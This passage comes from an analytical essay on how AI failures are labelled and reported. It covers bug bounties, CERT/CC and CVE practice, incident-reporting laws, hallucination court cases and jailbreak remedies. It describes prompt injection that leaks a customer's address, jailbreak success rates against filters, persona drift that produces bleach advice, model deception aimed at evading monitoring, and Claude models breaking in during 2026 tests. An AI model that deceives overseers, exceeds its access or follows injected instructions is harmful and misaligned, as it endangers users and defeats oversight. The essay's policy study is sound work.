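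Piao and colleagues suggest that companies accept AI flaws more readily when the policy names the security goal that was violated, and less readily when it uses what they call buzzwords, such as "jailbreak". Their data fit this, but can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of what happened, because a leak of customer records is worse for most companies than a chatbot that swears when told to. The reasons companies gave for excluding flaws mostly concern the flaws themselves. Eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five cited problems with reproducing the flaw.

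That last requirement is especially hard to meet for persona drift. Drift over ninety messages is much harder to demonstrate than a jailbreak, which a researcher can paste into a form, and the same conversation may go differently the second time. Microsoft asks for the conversation's ID number, which might let its staff see the whole exchange.

Written policies also don't always show what a company will fix. Cursor, which makes a code editor, doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities in its policy, yet Piao and colleagues note that it has patched them, including a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. Eight companies in the sample offered no reward for AI issues but gave another way to report them, such as a safety email address. Piao and colleagues don't specify which department receives those messages, though they suggest, as a deliberate simplification, that software engineers get the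 ordinary bugs and data scientists get the AI ones.

### One answer, three labels, two companies

Suppose a researcher reads about the bleach case and gets the same answer from both Claude and Copilot after a similar long conversation. She tries to report it to Anthropic and Microsoft under three labels.

Anthropic's main bounty excludes both "hallucination" and "jailbreak" by name. The policy doesn't use the word "misalignment", but it excludes all issues with the model's content and responses, so a report under that label wouldn't qualify either. The special bounty for universal jailbreaks doesn't apply, since one bad answer about cleaning a bathroom doesn't show how to get past the protections against weapons. All three reports should therefore go to the separate email address and earn nothing. Anthropic's invitation to write mentions "safety issues, jailbreaks, or similar concerns" but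 not hallucinations, so a researcher who thinks of the answer as only a factual error might conclude that Anthropic doesn't want to hear about it.

At Microsoft, she submits all three through the security portal as "AI derived harm". The label may matter more at the next step, when Microsoft sorts content issues by category and decides whether each is in scope for investigation. Unlike security flaws, content issues don't get a severity rating.

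The bleach answer best fits Microsoft's "Self-Harm" category under any label, because that category includes content that encourages "behaviors that may lead to physical or psychological injury". But a researcher who is choosing between hallucination, jailbreak and misalignment might never look there. A researcher who calls the answer a hallucination might choose "Information Integrity", but that category covers false content created with intent to deceive, and nobody intended to deceive the customer. One who calls it a jailbreak might choose "Malicious Uses", but that category covers help with harmful activities, particularly information that isn't widely available, and the customer was trying to get rid of mould. Misalignment has no category of its own.

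Her best chance at Microsoft is therefore to describe the injury without naming a cause. Under the published rules, mentioning the hospital matters more than which of the three labels she uses. The outcome is still uncertain, because Microsoft also considers the context and says its list of categories is incomplete.

A change in the facts would have a much greater effect. If a stranger had hidden instructions on a product page, and Copilot had read them and sent him the customer's address, Microsoft would treat the case as a prompt injection. It would rate the flaw critical if the customer hadn't needed to click on anything, and a good report of a critical flaw of this type earns $8,000. Even if the bleach answer were identical, it would be a minor detail of the security report.

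The customer would probably use none of these channels. She bought her sealant from a hardware shop and may not know which company made the model. Piao and colleagues didn't sample businesses that only put a chatbot on their website, but their preliminary impression was that such businesses hadn't adopted policies for AI flaws. They recommend that companies building on another firm's model either forward relevant reports to that firm or tell people which model they use. Until the shop does one of these, her complaint stays with whoever answers its email.

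### Vulnerability bodies and proposals for a single form

Researchers can also go to organisations that coordinate fixes for software flaws across companies. One of the oldest, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, has accepted jailbreaks at least twice. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) covered one product. Three months later, its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covered techniques that worked on several companies' services.

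The January note's title calls the flaw a "security bypass vulnerability", while its text calls it a "jailbreak vulnerability". The first term comes from ordinary computer security and may have made the flaw easier to recognise as CERT/CC's business. But we can't tell that from the notes, and the second note has "jailbreaks" in its title.

The CVE programme, which gives publicly known software vulnerabilities an ID number, leaves companies much of the decision about which flaws get one. OpenAI can assign these numbers for its own products, but under a November policy it does so only for technical security flaws and explicitly excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses (OpenAI, 2025). It also generally doesn't assign numbers to flaws on its own servers, where ChatGPT's models run. If a researcher found another ChatGPT jailbreak today, CERT/CC could publish a numbered note about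 it while OpenAI declined to give it a CVE ID.

Some researchers have a commercial alternative in 0DIN, a bounty programme run by Mozilla. Its *Program Scope* lists a reward of $500 to $1,000 for a technique that gets past a model's safety guardrails. It separately lists $2,500 for an "Interpreter Jailbreak", which means getting a model to break out of the restricted environment where it runs code. An interpreter jailbreak is a conventional security breach, which most of the companies above would want in their main bounty. Anyone routing reports by searching for "jailbreak" would mix the two types.

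In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the most developed proposal for reducing this confusion. They compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security bodies and incident databases. Some accepted only vulnerabilities, others only incidents that had already happened, and their categories of harm didn't match. Their forms ranged from 7 fields (OpenAI's security form) to 53 (MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems). Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know which channels existed, and developers often had two or three email addresses for different kinds of problem.

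The forms also tended to leave out details the repair team needs. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they must know the model version and whether the person used a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms had a field only for the model's name, or left the rest to an open text box. In the bleach case, an engineer who wasn't told that the answer came through a retailer's chatbot with its own prompt might test the model without that prompt and find nothing wrong.

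Longpre and colleagues built a single form for reporting any flaw, whether or not it has caused harm or anyone acted maliciously. Answers to the first few questions classify the report and determine which questions follow. The reporter can then send the same machine-readable report to several developers, coordinators and databases. The team developed the form with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

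Their design still asks researchers to classify failures, but a wrong classification does less harm because the report can still reach several organisations, one of which may recognise the problem. The design has less effect on how each company handles the report. Google could receive a standardised report and still decide that content problems belong in the feedback function. When several companies receive the same report, each may also reasonably assume that another will act on it.

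### Incidents that developers must report

Bounty rules are voluntary, but a few recent laws require AI developers to report certain failures. A single definition in these laws can cover failures from more than one of the four labels.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

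- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

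This law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The model must have contributed in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or evading its developer's control.

Misalignment comes closest to these definitions, though the law doesn't require anyone to use the word. Researchers' standard examples of misalignment include loss of control and a model that deceives its developer. A jailbreak wouldn't count on its own, but it would if it led to a catastrophe, for example because the user obtained working instructions for a weapon and released the weapon. An ordinary hallucination almost never qualifies, since a false statement isn't one of the listed ways of causing a catastrophe.

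Persona drift is harder to place, as the bleach case shows. The customer suffered a bodily injury, and the law doesn't define "loss of control". If the developer says the chatbot made a factual error, few people would call that a loss of control. If it says the model gradually left its trained character and stopped following its safety instructions, a regulator might at least ask whether the developer had lost control of it. The developer would probably answer that lawmakers meant something much more serious, and I think most lawyers would agree. Still, the choice of label here could plausibly affect whether a company files a report.

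New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows California's law closely but shortens the usual deadline to 72 hours. Both states require the model's developer to report, so the retailer in the bleach case would not have to file a report. California also lets members of the public submit reports, so the customer could send one herself.

The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its consequences. The term covers any incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to harms such as death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights. Longpre and colleagues cite Article 73, which covers high-risk systems such as those used in hiring, as a sign that governments are beginning to require incident reports. The EU has postponed the main duties for such systems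 until at least December 2027. But under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

A failure under any of the four labels can meet the European definition, but only if the harm is bad enough. It would matter more whether a night in hospital after breathing chlorine counts as "serious harm" than whether the chatbot hallucinated or drifted. A developer could call the failure a jailbreak and argue that the customer caused her own injury. The word "indirectly" in the definition makes that argument harder, because a model that gives dangerous advice has contributed to the injury even if the user asked it to drop the warnings.

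Despite their seriousness, the break-ins by Claude models during tests in 2026 don't fit these laws easily. Under California's definition, an intrusion that injures nobody and causes no catastrophe counts only if the model deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes. In Europe, it would depend on whether the intrusion seriously damaged property or breached protected rights. Outsiders can't readily check whether Anthropic filed a report in California, because the state exempts these reports from public-records requests. The state's annual summaries, which begin in 2027, will be anonymised and aggregated, so they are unlikely to reveal which company reported an incident or what it called the failure.

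## Hallucination: false statements as a product defect, a user's duty or a legal wrong

Most bug bounties exclude hallucinations, so the best public evidence about who deals with them comes from elsewhere. Google, a Canadian tribunal, judges in dozens of countries and a US senator have all had to respond to false statements by AI systems. Some called the problem hallucination, while others rejected the word. Some of the computer scientists who first used the term applied it to a result they were trying to produce.

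### From enlarged faces to chatbot errors

Faces in surveillance footage are often too small to recognise. *Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 2000) describes a program that enlarges them four to eight times in each direction. Enlarging an image from 24 by 32 pixels to 96 by 128, for example, requires sixteen times as many pixels. To fill them in, the program compares each part of the small image with the same part of several hundred training photographs and uses the fine detail from the closest match. Baker and Kanade wrote that the "additional pixels are, in effect, hallucinated."

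The program was designed to invent detail. On 100 test faces, its results were on average much closer to the original photographs than those of a standard enlargement method. On other pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, it did worse than the standard method. Baker and Kanade noted that people shown the enlarged face would be much more confident about whether they had seen the person before, although enlarging it had added no new information. A fluent false answer from a chatbot creates much the same problem. In a later paper, *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them* (2002), Baker and Kanade proposed "recogstruction" as another name for the technique.

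The word is older than their work, and *Why "Hallucination"?* (Pearson, 2024) traces both this use and a second one, for a fault. In image processing, Eric Mjolsness used it in 1985 for generating clean fingerprint patterns from random input, again on purpose. In text processing, John Tait used it in 1982 for a fault in FRUMP, an early text analysis program whose output could match its built-in expectations regardless of what the text said. Tait thought it would probably be better for such a program to produce no analysis and report that it couldn't process the text. OpenAI researchers made a similar recommendation more than forty years later.

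The chatbot sense resembles Tait's. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in 2015 about models that hallucinate plausible web addresses and mathematical proofs. In a 2018 paper, researchers working with Google applied the word to bad machine translations. They worried that even occasional hallucinations could make users lose trust in a translation system.

The writer Naomi Klein has argued that AI's promoters settled on "hallucination" because it lets them admit that their machines make mistakes while still promoting the myth that the machines have minds. Pearson was suspicious of this explanation because it was so satisfying. The word was in use decades before there were chatbots to sell, so the history doesn't support the idea that anyone coined it to mislead, though companies can still benefit from it.

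### Bullshit, confabulation and plain error

The best-known alternative to "hallucination" is "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue for the term in the Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. When Macbeth hallucinates a dagger, his eyesight, which normally shows him what is there, has failed. They argue that a chatbot is designed only to produce humanlike text, so nothing has failed when it gives a false answer. The same process produces its true answers, which they also count as bullshit.

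They give three reasons why the choice of word matters. A misleading term gives the public a wrong idea of the technology, and a psychological one encourages people to treat chatbots as human. Third, people who attribute agency to the program may shift blame away from its programmers and users. Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu, whose argument Pearson adopts, add that "hallucination" makes false output sound like an exception in a system that otherwise reports reality.

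The third reason is the weakest argument for replacing "hallucination" with "bullshit". People normally blame bullshitters, so "bullshit" could direct blame at the program as easily as "hallucination" could. Hicks, Humphries and Slater try to prevent this by stressing that ChatGPT cannot care about anything, but readers who see only the word "bullshit" will miss that qualification.

There is also some evidence against describing current models as indifferent to truth. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal activations carry information about whether its answer is likely to be correct. This doesn't mean the model cares about the truth, but developers can use that information when they train it to admit uncertainty, so "bullshit" makes the problem sound more hopeless than it is.

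Von Csefalvay (2025), in *Just noise in the neurons*, objects to the medical metaphor. We tend to excuse people whose errors come from illness, as the insanity defence in criminal law does, and calling a model's errors "hallucinations" encourages the same leniency, even though a model has no senses to malfunction. He thinks "confabulation", a clinical term for unknowingly inventing memories, is just as bad, and would rather say that the model is wrong. Yet he also regards such errors as a necessary feature of an architecture that generates text by probability. A developer could therefore agree to call the output wrong and still conclude that there was nothing to fix.

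Some researchers use "confabulation" more narrowly. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it for an answer that the model gives without enough knowledge to support it, and that changes arbitrarily when someone asks again. "Fabrication" sometimes has the same meaning for short factual questions. A product team can address this kind of failure by having the model answer twice and withholding the answer if the two versions disagree. In the bleach case, that check would catch a random invention, but it would probably miss a tip that the model had learned from a home-repair forum and repeated every time.

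None of these writers tested whether readers assign blame differently when the word changes, and neither did the blame experiments described earlier. Evidence of what happened when companies and courts used the words is less controlled, but it concerns people who had the power to act.

### Why a guess pays

Kalai and colleagues kept the word "hallucination" and changed the explanation. Their account has two mathematical parts, one for each stage of training.

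The first concerns what a model learns from text. Kalai and colleagues prove that, after the first stage of training, a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting an even mixture of valid statements and random errors. Misspellings are easy to spot, so the bound for spelling is close to zero. The model can only guess at birthdays that never appeared in training, so it sorts half of them wrongly, and the bound implies that nearly every such birthday it states will be false.

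The proof assumes that wrong answers far outnumber right ones and that the model's probabilities roughly match its training data. It holds even if the training text contains no errors. A product team looking for the bug that caused such a hallucination might therefore find none, because the model has done what its first stage of training rewards.

The second part puts the incentive to guess on tests into numbers. Suppose a test awards one point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know", and takes away *L* points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can expect a score of

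*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

if it answers. When a wrong answer costs nothing, *L* is zero and the expected score is simply *p*. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth 0.05 points, which beats the zero for admitting ignorance.

With a penalty, answering has a positive expected score only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make a model answer only when its confidence is above some threshold *t*, the test designer sets the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is then 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points, so the model should say that it doesn't know. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, a misprint, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.) A retailer that wanted 99% confidence before its chatbot answered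 questions about mixing chemicals would need a test with a penalty of 99.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine didn't penalize wrong answers or give credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave "I don't know" partial credit, but might still score it below a helpful answer containing a hallucination.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in Nature, tested the effect of these incentives by giving 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025. It also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. The safeguard lowered accuracy for all four models. GPT-5's share of right answers fell from 49% to 42%, but its scores under a one-point penalty imply that its share of wrong answers also fell, from about 44% to 14%. Anyone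 choosing by accuracy alone would therefore pick the version without the safeguard, which was wrong about three times as often.

They propose printing the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. With the rule stated, models with the safeguard scored higher than those without it at every penalty tested. (At zero penalty, where abstaining makes no sense, the safeguard picked the better of the two answers instead.) Without the safeguard, the models remained badly overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question.

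Under this diagnosis, the repair falls to the people who decide what counts as a good score. Some are a developer's training and evaluation staff, but others write public benchmarks or run leaderboards, often outside the company, which is why Kalai and colleagues call the remedy "socio-technical". A retailer's product team can add a search tool, but Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful. Users have even less influence over a model's training, though Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) responded to the research by urging newsrooms to develop their own tests.

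Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI when they wrote the preprint, and their explanation spreads responsibility over the whole field. That doesn't make it wrong, but a developer needn't wait for the leaderboards to change. OpenAI had already released the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy score. The researchers kept the word "hallucination" but offered a new causal explanation, which made a different group of people responsible for the repair.

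### Four public failures

In the four cases below, the people involved disagreed about what to call a false statement or about who had to answer for it.

| Case | Label | Rival label | Who acted | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Overviews, 2024 | Misread queries and poor sources (Google) | Hallucination (press) | Google; search staff, inferred from the remedy | Limits on satire, forum posts and the queries that get an overview |
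| Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 | Negligent misrepresentation (tribunal) | "Misleading words" (airline) | Tribunal, documented; chatbot team unknown | Damages; a planned chatbot update |
| Invented court citations, from 2023 | Hallucination (courts and researchers) | Bad faith, in some orders | Judges, documented | Warnings, fines, suspensions and filing rules |
| Google's Gemma, 2025 | Hallucination and unintended use (Google) | Defamation (Senator Blackburn) | Google; team unknown | Withdrawal from one website |

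### AI Overviews: Google resists the word

Google began showing AI-written summaries above its search results on 14 May 2024. About a week later, according to Quartz, users were sharing screenshots of summaries that recommended adding glue to pizza and eating a rock a day. Liz Reid, a Google vice president, published the company's explanation on 30 May.

In Google's *AI Overviews*, Reid wrote that the summaries "generally don't 'hallucinate'" as other language-model products might, because Google built them to show only information that top search results support. Reid said the errors usually came from a misread query, a misread nuance on a web page or a shortage of good pages. Almost nobody had searched for how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. One of the few pages on the subject was satire republished by a geological software company, and the summary linked to it. The glue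 advice came from a discussion forum. Reid also said that many of the screenshots were fake, including some about depression and about smoking while pregnant.

Journalists used the word anyway. GZERO Media's *Google Search is making things up* described the problem as AI systems hallucinating, and six weeks after Reid's post, Domus' *How's Google's AI-powered search, Overviews, performing?* (2024) still listed the glue among the product's hallucinations. Part of this disagreement comes from the two definitions. The advice to eat rocks was false but had a source, so it is a hallucination only under the definition that doesn't require a statement to be ungrounded, and only if the advice counts as plausible.

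The repairs fit Google's diagnosis. The company listed better detection of nonsensical queries, less use of satire, humour and potentially misleading forum posts, and tighter limits on when a summary appears, especially for health. These repairs change which pages the summaries draw on and which queries trigger them, so search staff probably made them, although the company's post uses only "we".

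If Google had accepted the word "hallucination", its engineers might have looked at the language model first, but they would still have found the satirical page among the search results. A more truthful model might have summarised that page just as faithfully. The technical cause therefore explains the repair better than the label does. Ownership may also have played a part, since Reid compared the errors to problems with older search features that the company already knew how to handle. Viral screenshots provided many of the examples Google used to find patterns to fix, and the attention led it to explain itself publicly.

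### Air Canada: a false answer without a technical label

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*, the chatbot suggested that a traveller could claim the reduced fare after the trip, but linked to a page on the same site that contradicted this. Air Canada refused Moffatt a refund.

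Before any ruling, the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Business Law Today reports that an airline representative said the company had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. This documents a plan but doesn't prove that anyone carried it out.

Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decided on 14 February 2024 that Air Canada had to pay damages for negligent misrepresentation. The question was whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and the answer didn't depend on how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have been an older kind of program, to which "hallucination" in the language-model sense wouldn't apply.

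The case is a direct test of Hicks, Humphries and Slater's worry about blame. In a passage quoted by Low (2024), the tribunal said Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It said the chatbot was still just a part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for the information on it.

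Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed automated tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, so other courts may reason differently. Still, the tribunal ordered payment under existing law without relying on any term for AI error, and it did not require engineering changes. Air Canada had already planned to update the chatbot in response to the customer's complaint, but an "update" could mean changing one sentence about bereavement fares or changing how the system answers every question.

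The hospital visit in the bleach case could similarly raise the question of whether the retailer took enough care. If a court followed the same reasoning, the retailer would gain little by saying its chatbot had hallucinated, though it might then try to recover the money from the developer.

### Invented citations: the person who files is responsible

Courts use the word "hallucination" freely, but the label hasn't protected people who rely on hallucinated material. In Mata v. Avianca, the first widely publicised case, lawyers filed a brief containing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such rulings, lists ten invented cases in that dispute. On 22 June 2023, a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty.

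Damien Charlotin's count has since grown quickly. It stood at about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and at 1,398 in Charlotin's list in early May 2026. By 10 October 2026 it had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026).

These are decisions that discuss hallucinated material, and many of them ended with only a warning. Vaquill's analysis of the American entries shows who was involved:

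- 885 concerned people representing themselves, and 587 concerned lawyers.
- Of the 587 entries for lawyers, 116 recorded a professional sanction.
- 158 recorded a sum of money, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204.38. These sums include the other side's legal fees as well as penalties.

The database lists the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of its 587 entries for lawyers. A judge can decide that a lawyer should have checked an invented citation without knowing which company's model produced it. A rule of civil procedure that doesn't mention AI already made American lawyers responsible for what they signed.

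One could describe the same events as product defects. Some of the tools come from companies that sell legal research to lawyers, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in tools that search legal sources before answering. In United States v. Farris, a lawyer admitted using one such product, Westlaw's CoCounsel. The appeals court said the risk of errors remains even when a trusted legal technology company provides the tool. The UNC review also describes a change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify in their filings that the cited authorities exist, which makes them responsible for checking whatever the cause of an error.

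Penalties depend heavily on what lawyers do after the error is discovered. In Mata, the judge found bad faith partly because the lawyers had made misleading statements to the court. In Fletcher v. Experian, an appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. A Colorado lawyer who falsely blamed an intern was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. Another lawyer said viruses and malware on his computer were to blame and had to pay $1,500. The same database lists all these cases under "hallucination", so the word alone doesn't determine the penalty.

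The duty extends beyond lawyers. After invented cases turned up in a murder prosecution, Georgia's Supreme Court suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and vacated the trial court's order. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist. In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court sanctioned a lawyer over police testimony that ChatGPT had invented for a murder appeal (The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*).

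These outcomes count against the idea that "hallucination" diverts blame from users, at least in court. They don't show that judges consider the developers blameless, because a judge dealing with a bad brief has authority over the person who filed it and usually no reason to summon OpenAI. The institution's powers limit the available remedies, as with the defective products that Felstiner and colleagues discuss.

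Penalties don't make the models more accurate, and their effect on users' behaviour is unclear. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) recalls expecting the publicity around the first case to deter other lawyers, and calls that expectation naive. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) examined 114 cases and found that they overwhelmingly involved lawyers working alone or in small firms, where there may be fewer people to check a draft. The number of cases is rising, but nobody knows how many filings now use AI without anyone noticing an error, so we can't tell from the increase whether lawyers have become more careless.

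### Gemma: "hallucination" against "defamation"

The two sides in the dispute over Gemma, a language model that Google lets anyone download, argued explicitly about the word "hallucination". The subject first came up at a Senate hearing. *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, says she questioned a Google representative there about invented news articles that linked her and Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, to false allegations of child abuse.

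Blackburn then learned how Gemma had answered when asked whether anyone had accused her of rape. The model invented an accusation from a 1987 state senate campaign and supplied links to support it. According to Engadget's *Google removes AI model after it allegedly accused a senator*, the links led to error pages and unrelated articles, and she hadn't run for the state senate until 1998. In a letter to Google's chief executive, Blackburn wrote that this was "not a harmless 'hallucination'" but "an act of defamation".

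She published the letter on Friday, 31 October 2025. Within hours, Google announced that it was withdrawing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models (Whitwam, 2025, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*). In a public statement that didn't directly answer her letter, Google said that people who weren't developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, and that it had never intended this. Android Authority notes that Google also acknowledged hallucination as a wider problem of language models.

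Google's remedy fits its claim that the wrong people were using the product. Removing Gemma from the website made it harder for casual users to reach, but developers could still use the model through Google's programming interface, as Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio After Senator Accuses Model* explains. The withdrawal would not stop the model from inventing the same story there. The OECD's *Google Suspends Gemma AI After Defamation Incident Involving U.S. Senator* (2025) describes the event differently again, as an incident involving misinformation and harm to reputation.

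The timing strongly suggests that the letter prompted the withdrawal, but it is much weaker evidence that the word "defamation" mattered. The letter came from a senator who had just questioned Google at a hearing, and it contained an embarrassing example that journalists could quote. An ordinary user who sent the same complaint through a feedback button, also calling it defamation, might have waited a long time for an answer.

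Google replied privately to the letter, and Blackburn (2025) responded on 19 November. By her account, Google had called the outputs unavoidable "hallucinations" inherent to all large language models and said that removing Gemma from AI Studio was enough. She rejected both claims and described the case as a "catastrophic failure of oversight" and part of a broader pattern of bias. The two sides now openly disagreed about how to label the same facts, but neither her letter nor her office's statement two days later mentions any further change to the model.

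An American public official who sues for defamation generally has to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility. Calling a false statement a "hallucination" helps a company argue that nobody there knew about it. Calling such statements unavoidable is riskier, because the company then concedes that it expected its model to produce some of them. Kalai and colleagues also dispute that hallucination is an inherent deficiency of language models.

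Eighteen months earlier, Google had used the word differently, to distinguish AI Overviews from products that hallucinate. The two positions are compatible, since AI Overviews relies on search results and a language model can also answer without them. Google rejected the label in 2024 and repaired its search system, then accepted the label in 2025 and restricted access. Neither of the remedies it announced changed the language model itself.

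## Jailbreak: failures attributed to the user

When Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, it said that people the model wasn't meant for had been using it. A company that calls a failure a jailbreak makes a stronger claim, that a user caused the failure deliberately. Sometimes that is true, and the company has good reason to act against the user. In other cases the user made an ordinary request, or got past a safeguard that may already have weakened, and people disagree about how much the user contributed to the failure.

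### From phones to chatbots

The word "jailbreak" came to AI from iPhone owners, who jailbroke their phones to install apps that Apple hadn't approved. Fortune (2023) calls the chatbot sense a homage to that practice. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told the magazine that people who jailbreak chatbots belong to a long Silicon Valley tradition of breaking new tools. Fortune dates the tradition to the 1950s, when people began hacking the telephone system. One jailbreaker in the article wanted ChatGPT to write a more convincing imitation of Ernest Hemingway.

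The jailbreak metaphor makes the person escaping seem more sympathetic than the jailer. People who jailbroke phones usually owned them and did no harm, except perhaps to Apple's business. In 2010 the US Librarian of Congress sided with the owners by exempting phone jailbreaking from the law against circumventing digital locks.

Current definitions of AI jailbreaking tend to be less sympathetic. In IBM's *AI jailbreak*, "hackers exploit vulnerabilities" to get past a system's ethical guidelines, and in TDWI's *What Is Jailbreaking?* (2026), users break through guardrails. Both describe an adversary breaching a barrier. An exception is *The intersection of artificial stupidity, creativity and ethics* (2026), which treats jailbreaking as a creative practice in which people deliberately confuse a model to push it outside its maker's intentions.

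Phone and chatbot jailbreaks differ most in the barrier they bypass. An iPhone's lock is code that checks whether Apple has approved an app. Much of a chatbot's resistance is a tendency it learned in training, which can weaken during a conversation without anyone attacking it. A filter is more like a phone's lock because it is a separate program between the user and the model.

### Filters, bans and usage terms

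If an adversary has breached a barrier, the obvious remedies are to strengthen the barrier and keep the adversary away from it. Filters strengthen the barrier. They are usually classifiers that check the user's message, the model's reply or both. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes classifiers that block replies automatically, with stronger protections for minors and for people who haven't logged in.

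According to the same post, when OpenAI detects someone planning to harm other people, it sends the conversation to a small team trained on its usage policies. The team can ban the account, and the company may alert the police if the threat is imminent. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. This process depends on whom the user might hurt, so it wouldn't apply to someone who jailbreaks ChatGPT to get a better imitation of Hemingway.

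The remedies that go with "jailbreak" differ from retraining the model or removing a feature mainly in whom they affect.

| Remedy | What it changes | Who usually runs it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | A program around the model | Trust and safety | False alarms, persistent attackers |
| Account ban | One person's access | Trust and safety | The person can open another account |
| Usage terms | What the company may punish | Trust and safety, lawyers | Little effect on people in distress |
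| Reward for universal jailbreaks | What the developer knows about its weak points | Trust and safety, with outside testers | Covers only the chosen subjects |
| New training | The model's behaviour towards everyone | Alignment and other training staff | Slower, and may not hold in long chats |
| Removing a feature | What anyone can do with the product | Product team | Legitimate users lose it too |

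In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers tested a filter against jailbreaks. They wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content, had a model generate examples of both, and trained classifiers on the examples. They then ran 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, of which 86% succeeded without the filter and 4.4% with it. The filter made Claude refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests and raised computing costs by about 24%. In a public test in February 2025, however, one participant found a universal jailbreak.

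A low success rate is less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If every attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, a person who made 50 attempts would get through at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.956<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.89.

Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from failures and may keep repeating a method that doesn't work. But the calculation shows why a company would combine filters with bans, which limit how many attempts a person can make.

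Bans also risk punishing innocent users, because genuine abuse is rare. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are abusive, and a filter catches 95 of them but wrongly flags 0.4% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 4,000 harmless conversations, so only about one flagged conversation in 43 will be abusive. A company that banned people on a single flag would mostly ban innocent users. To avoid this, it needs human reviewers, repeated flags or a good appeals process, all of which take time.

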